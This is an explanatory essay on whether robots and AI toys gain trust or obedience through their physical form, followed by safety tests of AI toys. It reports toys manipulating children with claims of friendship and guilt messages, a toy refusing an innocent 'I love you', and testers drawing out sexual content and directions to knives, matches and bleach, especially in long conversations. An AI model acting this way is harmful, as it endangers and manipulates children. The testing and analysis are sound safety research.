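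Pepper was generally less persuasive when it was in charge. Saunderson said in Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* that the team had expected the opposite, because people in authority usually persuade others more than equals do. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may not have accepted the robot as a legitimate authority, or may have felt it threatened their independence. The robot was also more persuasive when it offered money for correct answers than when it took money away for wrong ones.

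This result is easier to reconcile with the file-renaming experiments if believing a robot and obeying it are separate. Saunderson and Nejat measured whether people accepted a robot's opinion, while Cormier and colleagues measured whether people did what a robot told them to do. An employee can likewise follow a manager's instructions without accepting the manager's opinions.

Another possible explanation is that people trusted the helper robot more because they trusted Saunderson, the human experimenter who had vouched for it. Nobody had vouched for the robot in charge.

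Other experiments on robots in authority have also had mixed results. McClurg (2025) summarises several in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot if they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. When Hou and colleagues had people work with a human and a robot, whichever had authority influenced them more. But Jois and Wagner found that people may not accept a robot's authority to punish them. People seem to accept some robots in some positions of authority, so it is risky to generalise from a single experiment.

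### Do people trust the robot or the laboratory?

The main objection to nearly all of this research is that volunteers know they are in a study. They can reasonably assume that an ethics committee has approved it, that the building isn't really on fire and that someone responsible is nearby. On this view, the people who followed the robot through the smoke were trusting Georgia Tech rather than the robot, and might have followed a simple arrow sign too.

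The objection is strongest against overall levels of obedience, such as the 90% in the shock experiment, and weaker against differences between groups. Cormier's participants were in the same laboratory whether a person or a robot gave the orders, so trust in the laboratory can't easily explain why 86% obeyed the person and 46% obeyed the robot. But such a comparison doesn't show how many people would obey a robot at home.

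Booth and colleagues avoided most of the problem by testing people who didn't know they were in a study. They put a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two student residences at Harvard, where it asked passers-by, "Would you let me in?" Signs at the entrances told residents not to let strangers in, and an email less than a week earlier had warned students about thieves who got in this way. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of a made-up delivery company, and added, "I am making a delivery."

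| Robot asking to come in | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Disguised as a food delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Among people who were alone, disguising the robot as a delivery robot quadrupled the rate. The machine was the same, but it now had an obvious reason to be there. People who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for, while nobody said this about the delivery robot.

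In 13 of the 15 encounters where someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, people helped it through the door anyway. Some may have thought of a bomb only when the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Others may have assumed that the university's guards would deal with any danger. That would be a milder form of the laboratory objection, since even on a real campus people expect someone else to be in charge.

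In another experiment, by Agrawal and Williams, a robot guarded a building's exit. About 60% of people obeyed it, although nobody had told them it had any authority. McClurg notes that people obeyed more often if they saw the robot as more humanlike. But this compares different people's impressions of a robot, so it doesn't show that a more humanlike body would have made the same person obey.

Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, ran their experiment in a laboratory but told each of the 44 students that it was over. While the student waited for course credit, a small table on wheels drove in, carrying a tablet displaying a request to volunteer for a 300-question survey. The table was 95 cm tall for half the students and 132 cm for the rest, and otherwise looked the same.

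Students answered 133 questions on average for the short table and 81 for the tall one. They also felt more uncomfortable with the tall table, and more of them described the short one in positive terms, such as cute. Taller people tend to be more persuasive, so the researchers had reason to expect the tall table to get more answers.

Of the obedience experiments here, this one comes closest to changing only the body while keeping the words the same. But the result is fragile, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05) after adjustment for the students' height and age, and nearly as many students picked up the tablet from the tall table (15 of 22) as from the short one (17 of 22). The students also knew they were still in a robotics laboratory, so the design only partly answers the objection. A tablet lying on an ordinary table would have been a useful comparison.

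### Does the body or the role carry the authority?

The coaching experiments in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* are the most direct test, because the coaches all had the same role and a similar script, and only their bodies and locations differed. Each session ended when the participant asked to stop for the fifth time, and the researchers recorded how long people kept practising after their first request. They tested 60 civilians and then 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy.

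| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 min | 27.6 min |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 9.6 min | 8.8 min |
| Modified Roomba vacuum cleaner | 9.8 min | 11.4 min |
| Baxter, a humanoid about 1.8 m tall | Not tested | 7.8 min |

People continued more than twice as long with a person as with any robot. The robots all spoke with the same synthetic voice, and looking more human or being larger made no significant difference. People continued about as long with a vacuum cleaner that had a camera on top as with the humanoids.

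A coach's physical presence may have kept people going a little longer. Civilians continued for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on live video, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). These averages include the human coach, so the figures for robots alone could be higher or lower. The study also had no group without a coach, so some of the ten minutes with a robot may reflect people's own wish to practise.

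In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) also gave the experimenter's role in the file-renaming task to machines that hardly looked like robots. About 46% of people obeyed the humanoid Nao to the end, compared with 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a computer server with lights and a voice. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the body, but the results give no sign that a friendly humanoid shape gives a machine more authority than a computer server has. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that obedience depends more on the status people think the machine has than on its shape.

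The evidence so far suggests that a robot's role affects people's behaviour more than its physical form does. Replacing a humanoid with a vacuum cleaner or a server changed obedience very little, but giving one robot a delivery job changed people's behaviour a great deal. If this also holds for software without a body, a chatbot that a school or hospital has put in charge of something could have more authority than any toy.

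A toy bear is not in charge of anyone, so its influence would have to come from something other than authority. The short table suggests that people may do favours for a small, likeable machine even if they wouldn't take orders from it.

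## Does a long relationship with a device give its words more weight?

People often grow more comfortable with a robot over several weeks, and in some studies they also come to trust it more. It's unclear whether this makes them more likely to follow bad advice, because long-term studies have mostly measured feelings, learning and continued use.

### Why trust could rise or fall

Excitement about a new robot fades. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes a nine-week trial in an elementary school where children played with a humanoid robot less often as the weeks passed. It also cites a study in which some toddlers were ignoring the robot in their playroom after about two months. A longer relationship gives owners more chances to notice a device's mistakes, but they may also grow fond of it and feel that it knows them.

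A long record of correct answers can also make each mistake matter less. Suppose a child judged a toy by a simple statistical rule:

Estimated reliability = (correct answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

After four correct answers the estimate is 83%, and one mistake lowers it to 71%. After 200 correct answers it is 99.5%, and one mistake lowers it only to 99.0%. Real children don't calculate like this, and the children in Flanagan's word game lost trust faster than the rule predicts. But their partner had been right only four times before its first mistake, so the game can't show how a child would react after months of good answers from a bear.

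Comparing new owners with long-standing ones exaggerates any growth in trust, because disappointed owners stop using the device. *The Effects of Social Presence and Familiarity on Children–Robot Interactions* describes a home study by de Graaf and colleagues in which adults who used a robot for over six months reported being firmly attached to it. Others had expected more from it and stopped using it. If half of owners rate their trust at 8 out of 10 and the other half at 4, the average is 6. If the second half then quit, the average among remaining users rises to 8, even though no one's trust has changed.

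### The same people over several weeks

*The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment* (Van Maris, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) measured trust repeatedly over ten sessions in six weeks. Participants worked on a task with either a physical robot or an on-screen character. Trust rose significantly over time, but the type of device made no significant difference to it.

*The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment on Trust*, a thesis on the same experiment, also reports that people at first felt more uncomfortable with the robot than with the character, but by the end felt more uncomfortable with the character. A single-session study may therefore underestimate how comfortable people become with a physical device, even if novelty inflates their interest in it.

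People seem to decide quickly how competent a robot is. In *The persistence of first impressions*, 49 people played a geography game with a robot three times, several days apart, and their view of its competence settled sooner than their other impressions.

People may take longer to believe that a robot cares about them than to believe that it is competent. In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) measured cognitive trust (the belief that a robot is competent and reliable) separately from affective trust (the belief that it cares). Forty adults each had three conversations about personal concerns with a robot called Navel, all within an hour. Affective trust rose by 0.37 standard deviations from the first conversation to the third, while cognitive trust did not change significantly. The robot also interpreted a picture card in each conversation, and everyone got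 the same cards in the same order, so the cards may explain some of the change.

If the same pattern holds over months, a long relationship would mainly strengthen the belief that a device means well. A child could become more willing to try something her toy bear suggests, though she might not become more confident in what it tells her about the moon.

Two studies came closer to measuring whether people do what a familiar device asks. *Perceived human-robot relational structures* describes a month-long experiment by Bickmore and Picard with a virtual human that acted as an exercise adviser. People trusted the adviser more, and were keener to keep using it, when it remembered personal details and expressed empathy than when it kept to the task. However, they did not exercise significantly more, so it is not clear that the extra trust made them more likely to follow its advice.

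In the late 2000s, Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal gave each of 45 dieters a small talking robot, a computer with similar software or a paper log. People recorded their food and exercise for about 51 days with the robot, 36 with the computer and 27 on paper. This is fairly good evidence that a robot can keep people doing a useful chore for longer than a screen can. But the robot added a voice and a face as well as a body, and the dieters already wanted to keep a food diary.

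### Children and a furry storyteller

In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal followed 17 preschool children through eight storytelling sessions with a robot over two months. A hidden person controlled the robot, a DragonBot of the same type used in Breazeal's earlier experiment on responsive robots. Nearly nine in ten children called the robot their friend.

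Many children borrowed the robot's characters and phrases for their own stories. The researchers measured rapport by how closely a child's use of small words such as "the" and "but" matched the robot's, since people who get on well tend to match each other's. Children with more rapport copied more of the robot's phrases (a correlation of about 0.7 in each half of the study).

But rapport hardly changed over the two months. Copying increased among children who heard stories suited to their language level and fell among the others. On this evidence, what a robot says matters at least as much as how long a child has known it. Copying a phrase like "See you later, alligator" is also very different from following an instruction.

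Kory Westlund, in *Kids' relationships and learning with social robots*, describes a larger study with 49 children and a fluffy striped robot called Tega, again over eight sessions. Half the children had a version that mirrored their way of speaking, mentioned things they had done together and told them personalised stories. The other half had a version that was just as friendly but did none of this. Children with the first version felt closer to the robot, told it more about themselves and were more likely to say goodbye to it.

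Children who felt closer to Tega also learned more words, but this is a correlation, and talkative children might both bond with a robot more easily and learn words faster. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because both were friendly and expressive. It shows that remembering a child and adapting to her can increase closeness and disclosure, although a tablet character could do most of the same things.

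People can stay attached to a device after they stop learning from it. Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 families who had brought a reading robot into their homes in 2021, when their children were 3 to 6 years old. Four years later, the children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the families still had it. Some used it to play music, and others treated it as a keepsake or a member of the household.

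### Older adults

Companies also sell companion robots to older people, some of whom live alone or have dementia. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 14 residents of retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, would grow attached to a Pepper robot. Over four weeks, the robot gave each of them eight short talks on the wonders of the world.

Neither attachment nor trust rose significantly. The two highly attached people rated their trust at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 among the five least attached. This fits the idea that attachment and trust go together, but two people are far too few to establish it. Both were already highly attached when the researchers first asked, and trust may have led to the attachment rather than the reverse.

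Each talk lasted five to eight minutes, so participants spent about an hour at most with Pepper over the whole month. A child could talk to a toy for that long in one afternoon. Pepper also gave no advice, so the study can't show whether participants would have followed it.

ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, gives advice, such as suggestions to exercise or call a relative. The New York State Office for the Aging gave it to hundreds of older residents and in 2023 reported a 95% reduction in loneliness. The figure came from users, without a comparison group, and people who disliked the device may have dropped out. The figure also doesn't measure how often users followed ElliQ's suggestions.

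The evidence is stronger for Paro, a furry robotic seal. Wendy Moyle and colleagues ran a ten-week trial, published in 2017, with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some had Paro, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. People talked to and looked at the working seal more than the inactive one. Video recordings showed less agitation with Paro than with usual care, but agitation scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

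The trial kept the fur the same and varied the behaviour, which is rare in this field. But Paro only makes seal noises, so it can't give bad advice, whereas a robot with a language model could. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle (2007) describes Jonathan, a 74-year-old nursing-home resident with a robot doll. He wished it were smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than a person. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said. A doll with a language model could now have that discussion with him.

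### How AI toys encourage attachment

Some AI toys already have the features that brought children closer to Tega. In tests described in Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), Miko 3, Grem and Bondu often used the child's name, recalled earlier conversations and responded with apparent empathy. Miko 3 told a tester that their chats made it "so happy". When a tester raised concerns about overuse, Bondu replied, "I'm real as your friend."

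The toys also made it harder to stop using them. When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several messages. Murray and colleagues at PIRG also found toys that acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave. A child might stay out of politeness or guilt, even after losing interest in the toy.

Manufacturers have a financial reason to include these features. Some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child's attachment pressures parents to pay for more. In Common Sense Media's poll, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion and 56% said they did not.

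Researchers use memory for a similar purpose. *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, by Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, describes a robot designed to remember children so that they have a reason to come back once the novelty has gone. The older studies in which children lost interest may therefore underestimate how long a modern toy can hold their attention.

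Adults tested the toys, so the tests establish that the features exist but can't show how attached children become. A phone app can also use a child's name or beg her to stay, but she can hug a toy and take it to bed. Nobody has measured how much this strengthens the effect of the toy's words.

### When Moxie's maker closed

In December 2024 the company Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. It had sold Moxie, a roughly $800 robot companion for children aged 5 to 10. Moxie relied on remote servers for its conversations, so the company warned that the robots would soon stop working.

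Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the news, and some parents posted videos of their children crying over that news. The company later released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a computer at home.

The videos can't establish how common such grief was, since parents of indifferent children had little reason to film them. But they fit an older finding by Turkle, who gave 30 elementary school children Furbies, furry electronic toys that seemed to learn English. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured". A company that can switch off a child's companion device can presumably also change what it says overnight, while the child keeps trusting it in the same body.

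### Turkle's objection to machines that feign care

Turkle argues that when a machine makes eye contact, gestures attentively and asks for help, people feel they are dealing with a creature that cares about them. They look after the machine, grow attached to it and want it to care in return. It can't, so in her view the relationship is based on a pretence, even if it feels good.

Children have always loved teddy bears, which don't care about them either, but Turkle argues that robots are different. A traditional bear is passive and the child imagines its feelings, whereas a robot that cries "Hug me!" displays feelings itself. Knowing how the machine works may not change children's response much. Turkle and her colleagues spent half an hour showing children aged 5 to 13 that a robot called Cog ran on a list of instructions, but within minutes the children were treating it as a playmate again.

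Her more recent criticism also covers chatbots without a body. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she says in Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. If so, people might become less patient with friends who are tired or disagree with them. The studies of Tega and Pepper did not test this prediction.

In *Authenticity and Co-Design*, Boulicault, Phillips-Brown and colleagues defend robots like Tega, which some of them helped build. They warn against assuming that an unfamiliar kind of relationship must be inauthentic. For example, outsiders often describe wheelchairs as a burden, while some users regard them as part of their bodies. Boulicault and colleagues also point to the words children learn from Tega, and propose that parents, teachers and children help decide what kind of relationship a robot should offer.

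These benefits count in favour of a carefully supervised robot in a classroom, but a robot can be useful and still be deceptive. Consent is a better defence for adults, because they can judge whether the deception is acceptable and a four-year-old can't. The few participants who told van Maris and colleagues that Pepper was deceptive all found this acceptable, since a less expressive robot would have been unpleasant to deal with.

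For physical harm, the main problem with feigned care is that a child may take it as a sign that a toy's suggestions are safe. This inference is sensible with people, because someone who loves her will usually try not to put her in danger, but a toy's declaration of love provides no such evidence.

### Would an attached owner follow bad advice?

None of these long-term studies had a robot give bad advice to people who had grown attached to it. Researchers could test this by lending families a talking bear for three months and then having it make a harmless but odd request of the child, such as to put a favourite drawing in the bin. Other children would hear the same request from a bear that was new to them, or from a tablet character they had also used for three months.

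For now, the evidence is indirect and mixed. Attachment and trust tend to go together, but people did not exercise significantly more for a warmer adviser. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that a body could make personalised behaviour more persuasive because people are more likely to see it as intentional or caring. They cite an experiment in which a personalised robot tutor produced greater learning gains than a personalised voice or on-screen tutor. In another, people were more willing to keep using a robot than a smart speaker after the device had failed. The tutoring result does not show that people would follow a robot's bad advice, but the second result suggests that they may give a device with a body more chances after it makes a mistake.

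Attachment can increase the risk even if it has no effect on belief, because an attached child asks more questions. If a toy gives a dangerous answer to a fraction *p* of questions, and the answers are independent, the chance of hearing at least one in *n* questions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and a child asks a toy ten questions a week. If she loses interest after six weeks, she has about a 6% chance of hearing a dangerous answer. If she keeps talking to it for a year, the chance is about 41%. If she used an app for as long, her risk would be the same.

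## What have tests of AI toys found?

Adult testers have got several AI toys to talk about sex or to say where to find knives, matches or bleach, while other toys mostly refused. These tests don't show how often children hear such answers. The few researchers who have watched children play with AI toys noticed different problems, such as a toy that misheard a sad child and answered cheerfully.

### How the tests work

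A tester buys a toy, enters a child's age in its app if the app allows it, and talks to the toy. The tester asks some questions from a prepared list to make toys easier to compare, and also talks to the toy without a script to see what it says. The tester then judges the replies, sometimes with a rubric (a written guide to what counts as unsuitable).

In PIRG's November 2025 tests, Murray and colleagues set Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket) and the Miko 3 robot to a user age of 5. Kumma, the teddy bear that explained how to light a match, had no age setting. They asked all three toys about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and about sex, drugs and violence. They raised the mature topics early in a conversation, then again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. They also checked privacy, parental controls and features that keep a child playing.

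Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests of three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, that used a similar mix of prepared questions and free play. The testers used accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13 and rated the replies with the organisation's own rubric.

A toy can answer the same question differently each time, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the toy is safe. If a toy gives a dangerous answer in one of every 20 attempts on average, a tester who asks five times has about a 77% chance of never hearing it. A single dangerous answer is more informative, because it shows that the toy can produce one.

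What counts as unsuitable is partly a matter of opinion. Murray and colleagues also asked about religion, and Miko 3 told them that some Bible stories might be based on real events while others "are more like tales". Parents would disagree about that answer more than about telling a five-year-old where to find matches.

### PIRG's three rounds

PIRG bought four toys for the first round, but one of them, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection for long enough to test. The other three differed a good deal:

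| Toy | Dangerous objects it helped testers find | Mature topics in short talks | Mature topics in long talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Plastic bags | Often said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | Kept to its limits and refused to discuss weapons |
| Miko 3 | Plastic bags, matches | Usually referred testers to a grown-up | Could not sustain a talk beyond a few prompts |
| Kumma | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Discussed many sexual topics in explicit detail |

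All three toys told testers where to find plastic bags, which can suffocate a small child. Filters may miss questions about plastic bags because most conversations about them are harmless.

Kumma began talking about sex after a researcher had chatted with it about Peppa Pig and then brought up "kink". The bear explained the term, asked which kinds would be the most fun to explore and, in other conversations, introduced sexual role play between teachers and students. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to use the word or ask such questions in the same way, which makes the openings of these conversations artificial. The role-play scenarios are harder to dismiss because the bear brought them up itself.

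PIRG and NBC News published more tests in December 2025, covering five toys, according to Particle.news' *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content*. Miiloo, a plush toy from Miriat, gave detailed instructions for using knives and matches, and it repeated Chinese government positions. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny started with childish chat but talked about bondage in longer conversations.

The bunny did badly again when PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026. Daily Voice reports that the bunny and a stuffed panda from GoLabs gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and that their filters became less reliable as the conversations continued. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as 3, gave directions to batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags. A toy yeti, the Ebloma ILY, also gave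 testers directions to batteries and plastic bags (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*).

The bunny named several places where families keep plastic bags, then added, "Let's try checking those spots." Kumma told testers in 2025 where to find knives, and also advised asking an adult for help. Both answers contain the same sort of information, but the bunny's answer invites the child to start looking, which could raise the chance of action in the harm formula.

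Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review. PIRG's 2026 report called whatever fix resulted "insufficient". *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that other toys, including Kumma, had improved, and that Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when testers ended a conversation. Miko told Giella that PIRG had named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails.

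Amazon nevertheless removed Miko's toys in early December 2026, along with toys from GoLabs, Alilo and several other brands, the advocacy group Fairplay reported. Amazon now requires advance approval for any brand that sells AI toys. The removals evidently didn't depend on how well a toy had done in PIRG's tests.

PIRG did not choose its seven toys at random from everything on sale, so two failures among them don't show that about 29% of all AI toys would fail. A manufacturer can also change a toy's model or the model's instructions after a test, so a result from November may not describe the toy a child gets at Christmas.

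### Why long conversations go wrong

Murray and colleagues quote OpenAI's August 2025 acknowledgement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A language model bases each reply on the manufacturer's instructions and the conversation so far. The instructions make up most of that text at the start but may be only a small part after half an hour, and the model tends to continue the pattern set by its earlier replies. A user can also approach a forbidden topic in steps that each look harmless.

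Miko 3 avoided much of this in 2025 because it remembered so little. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and then asked it to name the colour, it couldn't tell him. Murray and colleagues point out that such a toy may be less engaging, but that unsuitable topics also have fewer ways to come up.

This creates a trade-off for manufacturers. Memory seems to have helped children feel closer to the robot Tega, but a toy that can follow a long conversation can also move into unsuitable topics with the child. The problem isn't inevitable, since Kumma cut off inappropriate talk in 2026 even during longer chats.

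### Tests by journalists

NBC News tested AI toys again in November 2026. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the worst case, a plush cat called Contixo AI Pixie-Paw that its maker advertised for children as young as three. The cat told testers about mass killings and rape in the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, and described how Soviet soldiers massacred Polish prisoners in the Second World War. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it online. Other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or had trouble spelling "apple".

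Much of what the cat said about Myanmar would be unremarkable in a newspaper, but it was unsuitable for the young children likely to hear it. It would be just as unsuitable for a three-year-old if it came from a tablet, so this is mainly evidence of an audience effect. A cuddly cat might make the words more frightening, or less, but we can't tell which from NBC's test.

*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that a plush bunny for toddlers gave sexualised replies. The bunny was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. A later article, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026), describes a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony.

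In the balcony case, which sounds like the most dangerous result, the tester supplied the idea and the toy repeated it. The case therefore provides no evidence that the toy would tell a child to jump without someone suggesting it first. An older brother could use such a toy to play a cruel trick, and a small child might take the words more seriously from the toy than from him, but a voice recorder can also repeat a sentence.

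### Why 27% and 4% don't conflict

Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' replies unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role play. In the organisation's poll, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, but it concludes from its testing that "the actual rate is much higher".

That comparison doesn't work, because 27% is a share of replies and 4% is a share of parents. If 27% of replies in ordinary use were unsuitable, a child who asked ten questions would have about a 96% chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply, so nearly every parent who listened in would have something to report.

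The 27% also depends on what the testers asked. Suppose a toy gives an unsuitable reply to half of all risky questions and 2% of ordinary ones. If half of a tester's questions are risky, 26% of the replies will be unsuitable. If only one in a hundred of a child's questions is risky, the same toy will give unsuitable replies about 2.5% of the time. Testers are right to concentrate on risky questions because they want to find faults quickly, but the resulting percentage can't be used to estimate how often children get unsuitable replies at home.

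The parents' figure is probably too low because parents can report only what they have heard or read. In the same poll, 33% of parents whose children use AI toys were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate. Bondu and Grem provide written transcripts that parents can read, but Miko 3 does not.

A rough calculation shows how much parents could miss. Suppose each child hears 100 replies and each parent overhears ten of them, recognising any that are unsuitable. If 4% of parents hear at least one unsuitable reply, the share of unsuitable replies, *p*, must satisfy:

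1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.04

This gives a *p* of about 0.4%, far below 27%. But over all 100 replies, a child's chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.34

So only 4% of parents could have something to report even if a third of the children had heard something unsuitable. The numbers of replies are invented, and real failures tend to cluster in long conversations instead of occurring independently, so the example shows only that the rate among children could be much higher than the rate parents report.

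The two figures also cover different toys and ages. The testers used three products with accounts for ages 6 to 13, while the poll questioned 1,004 parents of children aged 0 to 8, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). Only some of these parents have children who use AI toys, and those toys could be any brand. Parents may also be less likely than professional reviewers to call a remark inappropriate.

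### Watching real children

News reports sometimes don't distinguish testers from children. The summary of Carley's article describes chatbots engaging "children in sexual talk", but the people who talked to the toys in PIRG's tests were researchers.

Adult testers can only guess what a child would ask. Speech-recognition software also generally makes more mistakes with young children, who speak less clearly than adults. If the software misrecognizes a four-year-old's question, she may not get the dangerous answer that a tester got, and she may get a strange answer that no tester heard.

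Researchers at the University of Cambridge, including Emily Goodacre, watched 14 young children play with Gabbo, another soft toy from Curio, for a study published in 2026. When a three-year-old told the toy "I'm sad", it misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and suggested they keep having fun. The child could have taken this to mean that her sadness didn't matter. A tester checking for mentions of sex, drugs or knives would find nothing wrong with the reply, because it was poor only as a response to what she had just said.

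When another child told Gabbo "I love you", it replied with a stiff reminder to follow the guidelines. This looks like a safety filter reacting to an innocent remark. In a test for unsuitable content, a refusal normally counts as a success, so a manufacturer could improve its score by making the toy refuse more often, but the toy would then also refuse some children who had said nothing wrong.

The toy was also bad at pretend play. When a child offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. This is harmless, but it counts against the claim that such toys are good playmates. Some educators the Cambridge team spoke to thought the interactivity could be useful but worried about children forming a relationship with the toy. Many parents were keen to try one, even though they didn't know where to find reliable safety information.

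A smaller study in the United States suggests that children don't always warm to these toys. Researchers at the University of Washington invited eight children to campus to play with AI toys, according to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026). Schlosser writes in *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys* (2026) that the children were curious at first but soon became frustrated and then openly hostile.

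If that reaction is common, the failures that PIRG found in long conversations may be rarer at home than in tests, because a researcher's job is to keep talking for an hour, while an annoyed child can stop playing with the toy. But eight children on a university campus may behave differently from one child alone in bed with a toy she already likes. The two studies, with 14 and eight children, were also too small to show how often a rare but dangerous answer occurs.

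### No comparison with an app, and little evidence on injuries

None of these tests gave one group of children a toy and another group the same words on a screen, so they can't measure whether physical form changes the harm. They also don't establish that toys give worse answers than apps. Murray and colleagues thought it obvious that some manufacturers had made their toys more suitable for children than chatbots made for adults. Miko told Giella that its robot outperforms leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks. Miko has an interest in saying so, but it may well be true.

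In that case, a child who asks a toy about knives would often hear something milder than they would read in an ordinary chatbot app. The toy could then be the safer product even if its body made every answer more persuasive. Researchers could check whether the toy's answers are milder by putting the same questions to a toy and to the app for its underlying model, perhaps 50 times each.

PIRG and Common Sense Media base their warnings on what toys said, not on injuries to children who followed a toy's answer. Neither Daily Voice nor Tangermann mentions such an injury in their coverage of the 2026 tests, and it is unclear whether one has ever happened. Murray and colleagues put toy-related deaths and injuries treated in US emergency rooms at 150,000 or more a year among children aged 14 and under, but that total covers all kinds of toys.

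A lack of known injuries is weak evidence that the answers are harmless. A doctor who treats a burn will probably record that the child was playing with matches, but has little reason to ask who explained how to light one. Alexa's suggestion about the penny and the plug became public because a mother overheard it and posted a screenshot. If a toy keeps no transcript and says something similar when no adult is in the room, the child's parents may never find out.

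## How should a harm assessment count the device?

An assessor should count the device when it changes who hears an answer, whether they believe it, or whether anyone is around to stop them from acting on it. In a worked example with the match answer, supervision matters more than belief. For some other harms, the device hardly matters, and an assessor can judge the output mostly by its words.

### Judging the words or judging the product

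Content classification labels a reply by its words alone. A person or program compares the reply with a list of forbidden topics and marks it safe or unsafe. This is fast and cheap, so a company can check every reply before a customer sees or hears it. The reply gets the same label whether it goes to a laptop or a teddy bear.

If a company blocks the match answer everywhere, adults lose a harmless piece of household advice, but allowing it everywhere gives it to four-year-olds too.

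Product risk assessment starts with the thing on sale. An assessor asks who will foreseeably use it, how they will use or misuse it, and how badly that could go. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), assessors have to consider a product's age labelling, its vulnerable users, any functions that learn or change, and whether it looks like something made for children. They also have to consider separate items that determine how the product works, which would seem to include a language model on a remote server. (Toys have EU rules of their own, and this regulation covers only the risks that those rules leave out.)

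An assessor using this method can accept the match answer on an office laptop and reject it in a toy for three-year-olds.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much a judge misses by looking only at the words of a reply. They asked three leading language models questions about health and money. Another AI model scored each reply for safety on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a particular person whose circumstances it was given. For highly vulnerable people, the average score of the same replies fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with few vulnerabilities, it stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

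The researchers didn't check the AI judge's scores against those of human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The experiment is still evidence that a harm assessment should consider more than the words. But the researchers varied the information the judge received about the user, not the device, so the experiment doesn't show that the same words do more harm coming from a toy bear than from a tablet.

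In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question so that the models could adapt their replies, but this didn't fully close the gap either. A four-year-old is even less likely to mention that she is four and alone in her room. But a toy company, unlike a company that runs a chatbot for everyone, already knows roughly who will be talking to its bear.

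### Capability, interaction and wider effects

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, divides the testing of AI into three layers. It argues that context determines whether something a model can do will cause harm.

- **Capability** is what the system can produce. For Kumma, a tester would check whether the bear explains how to light a match.
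- **Human interaction** is what happens when people use the system. Here a researcher would study whether children understand the bear, believe it and copy what it describes.
- **Systemic impact** is the effect on society once many people have the product. For talking toys, this might include a change in the number of house fires, or children taking fewer questions to their parents.

PIRG's tests of AI toys belong mainly to the first layer, because adults recorded what the toys said. The experiments on trust and obedience belong to the second, though few of them used a language model. Nobody seems to have studied talking toys at the third layer.

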